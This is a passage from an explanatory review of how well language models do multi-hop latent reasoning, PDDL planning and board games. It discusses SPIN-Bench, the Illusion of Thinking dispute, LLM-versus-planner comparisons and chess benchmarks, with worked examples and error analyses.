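| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no count | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with count | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no count | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with count | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Missing knowledge can't explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single-hop questions correctly, so two independent lookups should succeed about 99 percent of the time. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly, and more than 95 percent at every number of hops. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimates a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning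 greatly inflated the scores.

Whether one lookup must wait for another matters more than the number of lookups. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 86 percent. A model can look up those two facts in parallel. When asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the models scored 36 and 7 percent. That question adds a lookup that cannot start until the model has computed the sum.

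Newer models can go further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Rohan Subramani, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on 24 handwritten questions, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Four of the questions identify a city in different ways but end with the same steps. The model has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

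| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| by name: Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| as the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Since the ending never changes, the extra hops at the start probably cause the decline. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. These limits are rough because each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times.

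Astra is a looped transformer, so it runs text through the same layers more than once. If the layer account is right, a bridge that the network finds too late to use on the first pass could still be used on the second. Subramani suspects that the loop helps for this reason, while OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show which explanation is right, because the models may also differ in size, training data and other ways.

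### What explains the drop in Diplomacy

The limits of latent reasoning explain less of the SPIN-Bench result than they might seem to. The Diplomacy prompt told models to think step by step, and the reply format had them list the player's units, their neighbours and rival provinces first, so they had written down most of the intermediate facts before listing the provinces they could attack. The prompt also supplied the facts, which makes them much easier to combine. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop and repeated the tables and the question, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions, all without written reasoning. The models in SPIN-Bench were older and weaker, but they didn't have to recall facts from memory either.

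One possible explanation is that the models did not know some of the rules. The prompt includes the rules that a unit can move only to a neighbouring space and that an attack needs more support than the defence, so models did not need to know these beforehand. But it also contains the warning "you usually made mistakes here" and an instruction not to list their own provinces as attackable. The warning suggests that this mistake was common and that some models misunderstood what counts as an attack. The model that sent a fleet to Budapest may also have failed to apply a rule about fleets.

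Failed composition, in which a model has the rule and every fact but doesn't combine them, may have affected the older models. It is less likely to affect recent reasoning models, since Opus 4.5 did well on chains of up to four hops when it could write out its reasoning.

The third possibility is that there are too many candidates to check. The player has to consider every space that each of its units can reach. Suppose a model judges each possible move correctly 95 percent of the time, and four of the moves are real attacks. With 20 moves to check, it will on average list 3.8 real attacks and 0.8 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.88. With 40 moves, it will list 1.8 false ones and its F1 will fall to about 0.79, although each judgement is just as reliable and takes the same number of hops. Planning also depends on listing the options, so this weakness would affect planning as well as answers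 to questions about the board.

SPIN-Bench's categories change several things at once, so its scores can't separate these explanations. Two simple changes to the questions could. The first is to ask about one unit and one province at a time, such as "Can the army in Picardy attack Belgium?", which removes the search. The second is to supply the joined facts as well ("The army in Picardy can move to Belgium, where England has a fleet with no support") and ask only how much force the attack needs. The explanations predict different results:

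| If the cause is | One unit and one province | Joined facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| missing rule knowledge | still poor | still poor |
| failed composition | still poor | good |
| too many candidates | good | good |

The errors would also help distinguish a misunderstood rule, which should produce the same mistake in many positions, from a long search, which should produce scattered omissions and false entries.

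Yao and colleagues ran a related test in which GPT-4o played France against six passive powers. When the prompt included both the step-by-step instructions and the factual questions, it won in 16 years of game time with 19 supply centres, the provinces that decide the game. With only the questions, it had 17 centres after 20 years, and with neither, it had 15. This fits the idea that writing out the facts helps, but the differences are small and seem to come from a single game in each condition.

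A harness can also combine the facts for the model. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues refined the text description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish full games. For each unit, the description lists the neighbouring provinces, who controls them and which units are there. For example, the entry for an Italian army in Venice includes the Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste. Finishing a game doesn't require playing it well, and the new description makes both combining facts and search easier, so the result doesn't show which of the two had limited small models.

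## Making a plan alone

A planning agent has to choose its actions and order them so that the later ones remain possible. Single-agent planning problems test this ability most cleanly, because failures cannot be due to an opponent or bad luck.

### A three-block problem

PDDL describes a state as a list of true facts and treats anything missing from the list as false. An agent can take an action only if the action's preconditions are on the list, and the action's effects add some facts and remove others. Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing lies on top of it.

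| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table, x is clear, the arm is empty | the arm holds x | all three preconditions |
| put down x | the arm holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the arm is empty | the precondition |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the arm is empty | the arm holds x, y is clear | all three preconditions |
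| stack x on y | the arm holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the arm is empty | both preconditions |

Take the start from the earlier example, with C on A and B alone on the table, but make the goal a full tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

An agent that starts with "A on B" can achieve that half of the goal in only four actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. It then needs B on C, so its fifth action is to pick up B. But B is no longer clear because A is on top of it, so the fifth action breaks a precondition and the checking program rejects the plan. If the agent starts with "B on C" instead, it can stack B on C at once, but C is still on A. This leaves A at the bottom of the pile, and the agent has to take the pile apart again.

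Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. An agent that finishes one half of the goal before thinking about the other has to undo its own work, whichever half it starts with. So even with three blocks, an agent needs to know more than which actions are legal.

### Broken rules and missed goals

Yao and colleagues sorted the failures on SPIN-Bench's 1,280 planning tasks by type. "Other errors" in the table are mostly replies that the checking program could not read.

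| Model | Solved | Broke a constraint | Legal, but missed the goal | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 6.1% |
| o1-mini | 13.2% | 68.9% | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 81.6% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

GPT-4o wrote a legal plan for only about 12 percent of the tasks, but 71 percent of those plans reached the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote legal plans for 65 percent of the tasks, but only 31 percent of those plans reached the goal. Yao and colleagues conclude that Claude was good at retrieving the facts it needed but bad at reasoning towards the goal, while GPT-4o often failed to check preconditions.

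That reading is plausible, but the categories are not fully separate. A short plan has fewer chances to break a rule, so a model that tends to stop early will produce many legal plans that miss the goal. GPT-4o's few legal plans probably came from the easiest tasks, where the goal is also easy to reach. A plan that breaks a constraint at its third action might also have missed the goal, but the table counts only one failure.

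### Does the number of states explain the failures?

To find what made some planning domains harder than others, Yao and colleagues compared o1's accuracy in ten domains with the average number of legal actions per step and with the total size of the state-action space. Accuracy was more closely related to the state-action space, falling as the space grew. They infer that all the branching ahead makes planning harder for the model, even when it has few choices at any one step.

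A problem can have a huge number of states but only a few legal actions in each. With three blocks, Blocksworld has 22 states (counting those in which the arm holds a block) and at most three legal actions in any state. With ten blocks, it has about 105 million states but at most ten legal actions. So when a model struggles with ten blocks, the cause is clearly not that it has too many actions to choose from at each step.

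Even so, ten domains are too few to support the inference. If the correlation between accuracy and size were −0.7, the 95 percent confidence interval with ten data points would run from about −0.92 to −0.13, or from a very close relationship to almost none. Showing that one measure predicts accuracy better than the other requires even more data. The analysis also covers only one model.

The domains also differ in plan length and in how often they appear in training data, and models did worse on the numerical tasks than on ordinary ones. Any of these differences could produce the correlation. A better test is to make a single puzzle bigger without changing its rules.

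### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers at Apple ran that kind of test in June 2025, setting off the best-known argument about planning in language models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes, including a version of Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

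The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The player must move the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller discs back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but beyond some size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight discs. The models also started to write shorter chains of thought near that size, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

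*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. The models had to print every move, and at about 10 tokens per move, the larger solutions didn't fit in the 64,000 tokens they could write. One model, asked for a long solution, described the pattern and said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right.

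Lawsen also found a plain mistake in the river-crossing experiment. In this puzzle, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Those puzzles have no solution, but the models got a zero for not solving them.

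In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They kept their conclusion because the models failed long before reaching the token limit. The ten-disc solution has 1,023 moves, and the models typically made their first illegal move within the first 100 or so. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write. That could explain why an answer stops early, but it doesn't explain an illegal move near the start very well.

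Compounding errors, which also limit state tracking, could produce such a sudden collapse whatever the token limit:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Chance of no error at 99% per move | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 | 0.03% |

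A model that gets 99 percent of its moves right would usually solve five discs, rarely solve eight, and make its first mistake in a long solution around move 100. This is close to what Shojaee and colleagues observed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this account with a Hanoi test that used ten discs with randomly ordered labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. As the number of requested moves grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve matched a model in which small random errors add up.

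Some of the Apple results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its word choices, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, although a model can make occasional mistakes without randomness.

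Their finding that the solution procedure didn't help is weaker than it sounds. For the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure in the prompt gives the solution without any search, so failing to follow it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out steps, not finding them. The researchers repeated the test on a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers to show that the result was general. But the procedure they supplied there tries every move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to do the whole search.

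Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, even though each answer was short, so output limits can't fully explain the failures. The failures could still all come from accumulated errors, because working in stages doesn't reduce the total number of moves.

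By contrast, when the river-crossing test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take almost 200 trips. It also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, an 11-trip puzzle that the models in the Apple experiment had mostly failed. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

With a boat for four, the same method works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule is never broken, and 100 pairs need 197 trips. No such method exists with a boat for three, so the player has to split pairs up and check who is left with whom.

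This is also the best evidence against taking SPIN-Bench's correlation to mean that more states in themselves make a problem harder. Five pairs and a boat can be arranged on the two banks in 2¹¹ (2,048) ways, counting the forbidden ones. With 100 pairs there are 2²⁰¹ (about 3 × 10⁶⁰) ways, yet the larger puzzle was far easier. A large state space is no obstacle to a model that has found a routine it can repeat. Domains with more states may be harder on average because fewer of them have a routine that a model knows.

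Both sides overreached. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles but wrong to blame output limits for the other failures. Shojaee and colleagues found real failures, some on short puzzles. But the Hanoi collapse reflects the difficulty of carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake more than the difficulty of planning. The failure on an 11-trip crossing is hardly a fundamental limit of reasoning models, since another model from the same year could solve it.

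Newer models still collapse, but on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to the fifth or sixth level, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview close behind, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the harder kinds. The models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi, which has a simple repeating pattern, and failed earlier on Rubik's Cube and the checkers puzzle. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) finds that, on a different kind of reasoning test, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 collapse at great depth when they can't run code.

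### Newer models against conventional planners

Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi have a known solution method, so they are a poor test of whether a model can find a plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a more demanding test, with 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. A 2026 version adds newer models. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench, an older test.

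Each model received the tasks in PDDL and had one attempt at each, without tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, against 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a common baseline planner. The GPT models improved very quickly, from no tasks solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5.

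Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the tasks, such as "stack" and "clear", with a random string, so a model could no longer use what it knew about blocks or lorries. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, with the results for random names after the slash. Names don't affect the planners, so each planner has only one result per domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
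|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 |
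| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 / 231 | 205 / 152 |

The totals for Gemini and Scorpion Maidu are close to a tie, given that Gemini had one attempt at each task. Gemini's lead also depends on the choice of domains, because it comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Over the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 to 156.

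The models trail most clearly in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, probably for different reasons. Miconic is easy to solve in principle, since a lift can fetch and deliver its passengers one by one, and all three planners solved every task. But with hundreds of passengers the plan has more than 1,000 steps, and a single error makes it invalid, although GPT-5 once produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Rovers requires the agent to divide observation and communication tasks among several vehicles that travel by different routes.

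With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 percent fewer. Gemini compensated for the missing words with much longer chains of thought, which sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens. Its reasoning also showed that it often identified a domain from its structure alone, such as Sokoban from a task about pushing things around a grid. It did this for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so some of its success there could come from having seen similar problems in training.

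But recognition doesn't seem to have mattered much. The number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it never recognised, and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. If the model had depended on recalling familiar problems, the number should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains.

The comparison doesn't account for computing resources. The planners run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A planner that fails after 30 minutes might succeed with more time or memory, so its score depends partly on how much of each it is given.

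Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and did not test optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which can take many more moves than necessary. Suppose the top two blocks of a 100-block tower are in the wrong order. Swapping them takes four moves, but taking the whole tower apart and rebuilding it takes 198. Either plan would count as a solution. A specialised program can quickly find a near-optimal plan in Blocksworld, but finding an optimal one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Conventional planners still have a clear advantage when the plan has to be optimal.

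*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tests how well Gemini 3 Pro finds optimal plans for stacking blocks. The model still did well when the experimenters disguised the task as an abstract graph problem. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps, which suggests that it worked down each tower block by block. But block stacking has an unusually simple structure, so success there is weak evidence that the model can find optimal plans in a domain like Sokoban.

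### Checking steps and working out what is reachable

Results are uneven across domains, so planning may not be a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using a method from educational testing. They gave smaller open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are legal now or which facts change after an action. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether an action could ever become legal, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. For example, if C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B, then A must become clear at some point.

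The simplest statistical model gives each language model one ability θ and each question one difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

It is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and rises towards 100 percent as ability exceeds it. Huang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives and found the best balance of fit and simplicity in a product of two abilities:

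p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

When the chances of success on two abilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds the question's first difficulty by 3, but its second ability falls short of the second difficulty by 2. Its chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.12, or 11 percent. Doubling the first margin to 6 raises the chance only to 12 percent. If one ability could replace the other, so that the margins were added, the same improvement would raise the chance from 73 to 98 percent.

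The questions that loaded mainly on the first ability were about checking local steps, and those that loaded on the second were mostly about what is reachable. The first ability rose steeply with model size, by 4.34 per unit of log size, and by another 1.81 when the model wrote out its reasoning. The second hardly changed with size (+0.07) and was slightly lower with written reasoning (−0.39). Letting the models keep notes in files while they searched didn't raise the second ability either.

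In one question of the second kind, about a delivery problem, the model had to name an action that could never become legal. One correct answer was to unload a package from an aeroplane at a place with no airport, which the aeroplane could never reach. The model instead named a flight between two airports that was already legal at the start. It applied the rule that flights need an airport at both ends but misidentified which places were airports.

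There is modest evidence for two abilities. The two-ability product correctly predicted 86.1 percent of the answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7 percent for a single ability. The hardest type of question, about actions that can never become legal, had so few right answers that any improvement there would have been hard to detect. The models got only about 3 percent of these questions right when they had to produce the action themselves, but more than 60 percent when they could choose from options or answer yes or no. Guessing accounts for some of that difference, but recognising an unreachable action also seems much easier than finding one.

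Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, which raised its accuracy on questions about reachable facts from 55 to 70 percent. A partial list lowered it to 37 percent, perhaps because the model treated anything missing from the list as unreachable. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the content of the list mattered. The full list barely helped with the other two types of reachability question. Accuracy on actions that can never become legal rose from 7 to 10 percent, and accuracy on facts that every plan must pass through did not rise. Those questions therefore require more than knowing what is reachable.

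The number of possibilities doesn't explain difficulty on the second ability well either. Across about 1,000 questions, difficulty correlated only weakly with a measure of branching (0.16), and questions from problems with longer plans tended to be easier.

Huang and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none of the leading commercial systems. An ability that does not improve between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters could still improve in much larger models or with different training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, which would fit a continuing weakness in identifying which states are still reachable. But Sokoban is also hard for conventional planners, and one of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved only 22.

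## Looking ahead against an opponent in board games

An agent that plans alone can fail only through its own mistakes, but in a board game an opponent also chooses moves to spoil the agent's plan.

### A tic-tac-toe position with one good move

A player using minimax chooses the move that leaves them best off after the opponent's strongest reply. In the position below, it is X's turn. A win for X counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

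| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | X | |
| Centre | O | | O |
| Bottom | X | O | X |

| X's move | What happens after each reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| centre | O top left, X wins at top right (+1); O top right, X wins at top left (+1) | +1 |
| top left | O centre, O wins (−1); O top right, X wins in the centre (+1) | −1 |
| top right | O centre, O wins (−1); O top left, X wins in the centre (+1) | −1 |

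Each of the three moves gives X two ways to complete a line on the next turn, so a player who considers only X's chances would rate them equally. But O already has two squares in the centre row, and only a move in the centre stops O from completing it. X therefore wins by playing in the centre and loses by playing in either corner.

### Why lookahead runs out

A program can check every position in a small game. The table uses the sizes that Yao and colleagues list for their three board games, and its last column assumes a program that checks a billion positions per second.

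| Game | Positions | Lines of play | Time to examine every position once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 10³ | 10⁵ | a millionth of a second |
| Connect Four | 10¹³ | 10²¹ | about 3 hours |
| Chess | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹²³ | about 3 × 10²⁷ years |

Many lines of play lead to the same position, so a program can save a lot of work by storing its results for positions it has already examined. Following every line in Connect Four one by one would take more than 30,000 years. A program can also skip branches. Once it finds that O can win in reply to X taking the top-left corner, it doesn't need to examine O's other reply. At best, this method, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the number of lines to about its square root, which for chess is still more than 10⁶¹.

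Chess programs search only part of the way to the end of a game, and a language model that writes out its thoughts has to stop much sooner. With 35 options per turn, there are 1,225 possible sequences in which each side moves once and about 1.5 million in which each moves twice. At 10 tokens per sequence, a model could list the shorter ones in about 12,000 tokens, but the longer ones would take 15 million. The model has to pick a few promising moves, and it will blunder if it leaves out the opponent's best reply.

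### SPIN-Bench's board games

In SPIN-Bench's tic-tac-toe games against a perfect solver, o1-preview drew 90 percent and o1 drew 70 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 drew 10 percent and GPT-4o drew none. Each model probably played only ten games, so o1's true draw rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent. But even one loss shows a mistake, because a player who makes no mistakes cannot lose at tic-tac-toe.

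The draw rates of zero in Connect Four and chess reveal little about how well the models play, since even a flawless player would never draw against the Connect Four solver, and full-strength Stockfish beats every human. The solver's record of no losses in Connect Four is more informative, because a flawless player would beat it whenever the player moved first. The solver computes the exact value of each position, so the experimenters could also have counted how many moves a model made before it turned a winning position into a losing one.

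SPIN-Bench measures move quality by how often a model chooses one of the solver's best three moves, which is easier to do by chance when there are fewer legal moves. o1 did so 83 percent of the time in Connect Four and 46 percent in chess, but random play would do so about 43 percent of the time in Connect Four and about 9 percent in a chess position with 35 legal moves. Relative to chance, o1 did better in chess. The measure also doesn't account for how bad a move is. In the tic-tac-toe position above, X has three legal moves, so all three count as top moves, including the two that lose.

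Yao and colleagues also had people play against the models in the two smaller games, as a baseline for "average or expert humans". In tic-tac-toe, the human Elo rating was 1,415 and o1-preview's was 1,263. In Connect Four, the human rating was 1,692 and o1-preview's was 1,377. At these ratings, the human would be expected to score about 71 percent of the points against o1-preview in tic-tac-toe and 86 percent in Connect Four. The human lead was larger in the harder game, though it's unclear how strong the human players were.

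Illegal moves ended many chess games between the weaker models, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. Mistral 7B lost about 96 percent of its chess games by making ten illegal moves in a row, Llama 3.2 3B lost 90 percent this way, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 86 percent. (Yao and colleagues label these rates as percentages, but they seem to be fractions, since Mistral's 0.962 matches 50 of its 52 games.) Models almost never lost this way in Connect Four.

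Models did not always make more illegal moves in more complex games. Llama 3 70B made 41 per 100 turns in tic-tac-toe, 26 in Connect Four and fewer than 5 in chess. Yao and colleagues suggest that naming a square by row and column is harder than naming a single column. That could explain why models made fewer illegal moves in Connect Four than in tic-tac-toe, but not why some made even fewer in chess, which also uses two coordinates. o1-preview made no illegal moves in chess and still lost every game to Stockfish, so it must have chosen badly among legal moves.

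### Three ways to choose a bad move

A player can choose a bad move because it misreads the board, fails to look ahead, or misjudges the position that a line of play leads to. In the tic-tac-toe position, X could lose by overlooking one of O's marks in the centre row, or by noticing its own two threats and not checking O's reply. Misjudgement matters more in chess, where a player has to stop looking ahead long before the game is over and decide whether the resulting position is good.

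In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) checked models' reasoning at each turn to find where it went wrong. They had 17 models play eight games against one another. Before each move, a model had to answer two or three questions about the position, and a program checked the answers. In tic-tac-toe, they prompted models to check every row, column and diagonal for squares where either player could win immediately.

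GPT-4o had the highest average score on these questions, 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.61 in tic-tac-toe but 0.18 in Connect Four, where the highest score was 0.19. Yet GPT-4o had the best Connect Four record, and its wins minus its losses equaled 45 percent of its games. Beating other models is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the position, since its opponents may understand it even less.

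In one tic-tac-toe game, Llama 3.1 70B played O on a board where the bottom-right corner would have completed a line for either side. With a generic instruction to think step by step, it played in the top-right corner and claimed that this gave X no immediate chance to win. With the detailed prompt, which told it what to look for, it checked the lines through the bottom-right corner, played there and won. It could therefore read the board correctly, so the mistake under the generic prompt was probably a failure to search.

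Detailed prompts did not help every model. With them, GPT-4o won 12 of 20 Connect Four games against a copy of itself using the generic prompt, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 10 of 20.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested board reading, move choice and puzzle solving separately. In the reading test, a model had to identify the piece on a given square and list all its legal moves. In the move test, it chose a move in one of 1,000 positions from games between models. The puzzle test used 1,008 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, and a model had to find every move of the solution.

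| Player | Listed moves that were legal | Chose one of the best three moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.5% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.6% | 18.2% | 7.2% |
| Maia-1100 | – | 78.3% | 74.6% |
| Random legal moves | – | 14.8% | 0.7% |

Maia-1100 is a chess program that imitates amateur players. It beat all the language models in the table at choosing moves and solving puzzles, and none of the models in the study could defeat it in a game. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally good at reading the board, but o3 solved four times as many puzzles. Failure to search is the more likely cause of that difference, since puzzles usually have a forced solution and misreading single pieces can't explain it.

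The puzzle scores exaggerate the difference in skill, however, because one wrong move fails the whole puzzle. A player who finds each move 80 percent of the time solves only 51 percent of three-move puzzles. Puzzle scores are also only a rough guide to playing strength. On Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a human player rated 2,035 solved 15 of 20 puzzles, as many as a player rated 2,400, while a player rated 2,265 solved only 10.

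Listing one piece's legal moves is also easier for models than keeping track of a whole position. When Liu and colleagues did not provide a list of legal moves, 17.5 percent of the moves DeepSeek-R1 chose were illegal, although more than 99 percent of the moves it listed for single pieces were legal. The limit of 16,384 tokens per reply may have caused some of these failures. In the "blindfold" version, models had to reconstruct the position from the moves played so far, and DeepSeek-R1's share of legal moves fell from 82.5 to 44.6 percent. Losing track of the position can make even a strong model play worse. For o3, the share of legal moves fell only from 98.0 to 86.9 percent, but the share of moves that were among the best three fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent.

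Writing out their reasoning before choosing a move barely helped models that had no special training in reasoning. GPT-4.1 chose one of the best three moves 29.3 percent of the time when it could reason in writing first and 28.7 percent when it had to answer at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 18.2 and 17.9 percent. Perhaps these models described the position without comparing lines of play.

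None of these tests isolates misjudgement. The rotated-board test comes closest, since models gave very different values to equally good positions, but they also often seemed to misread the board.

### Playing against random moves and a chess engine

*LLM CHESS* tests whether models can play a full game of chess. Each model played Black in 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The model had to request the board and the legal moves through separate actions, and it saw no record of earlier moves. It lost if it used ten exchanges in one turn without making a move, or gave three invalid replies in a row. A game ended in a draw after 100 moves by each side.

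| Average result | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The random player almost never won through its own moves. Most models lost because they could not produce a valid action, so their losses are weak evidence of how they search. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60 percent of its games this way. GPT-4.1-mini is a weaker player but follows instructions well. When it turned suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into actions, every game was played to the end and the win rate rose sharply.

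But some models followed the instructions and still rarely won. GPT-4o never broke them, yet it drew 90 percent of its games and won only 3 percent. Its games lasted 195 single moves on average, close to the limit of 200. It could make legal moves against an opponent with no plan but couldn't work out how to deliver checkmate. Only o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 games.

The format of the test affected the results almost as much as the model did. When the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini's score at low effort rose from 73 to 97 percent, counting draws as half a win. Writing the board in FEN notation instead of chess symbols raised its score to 95 percent, though neither change made the chess itself easier.

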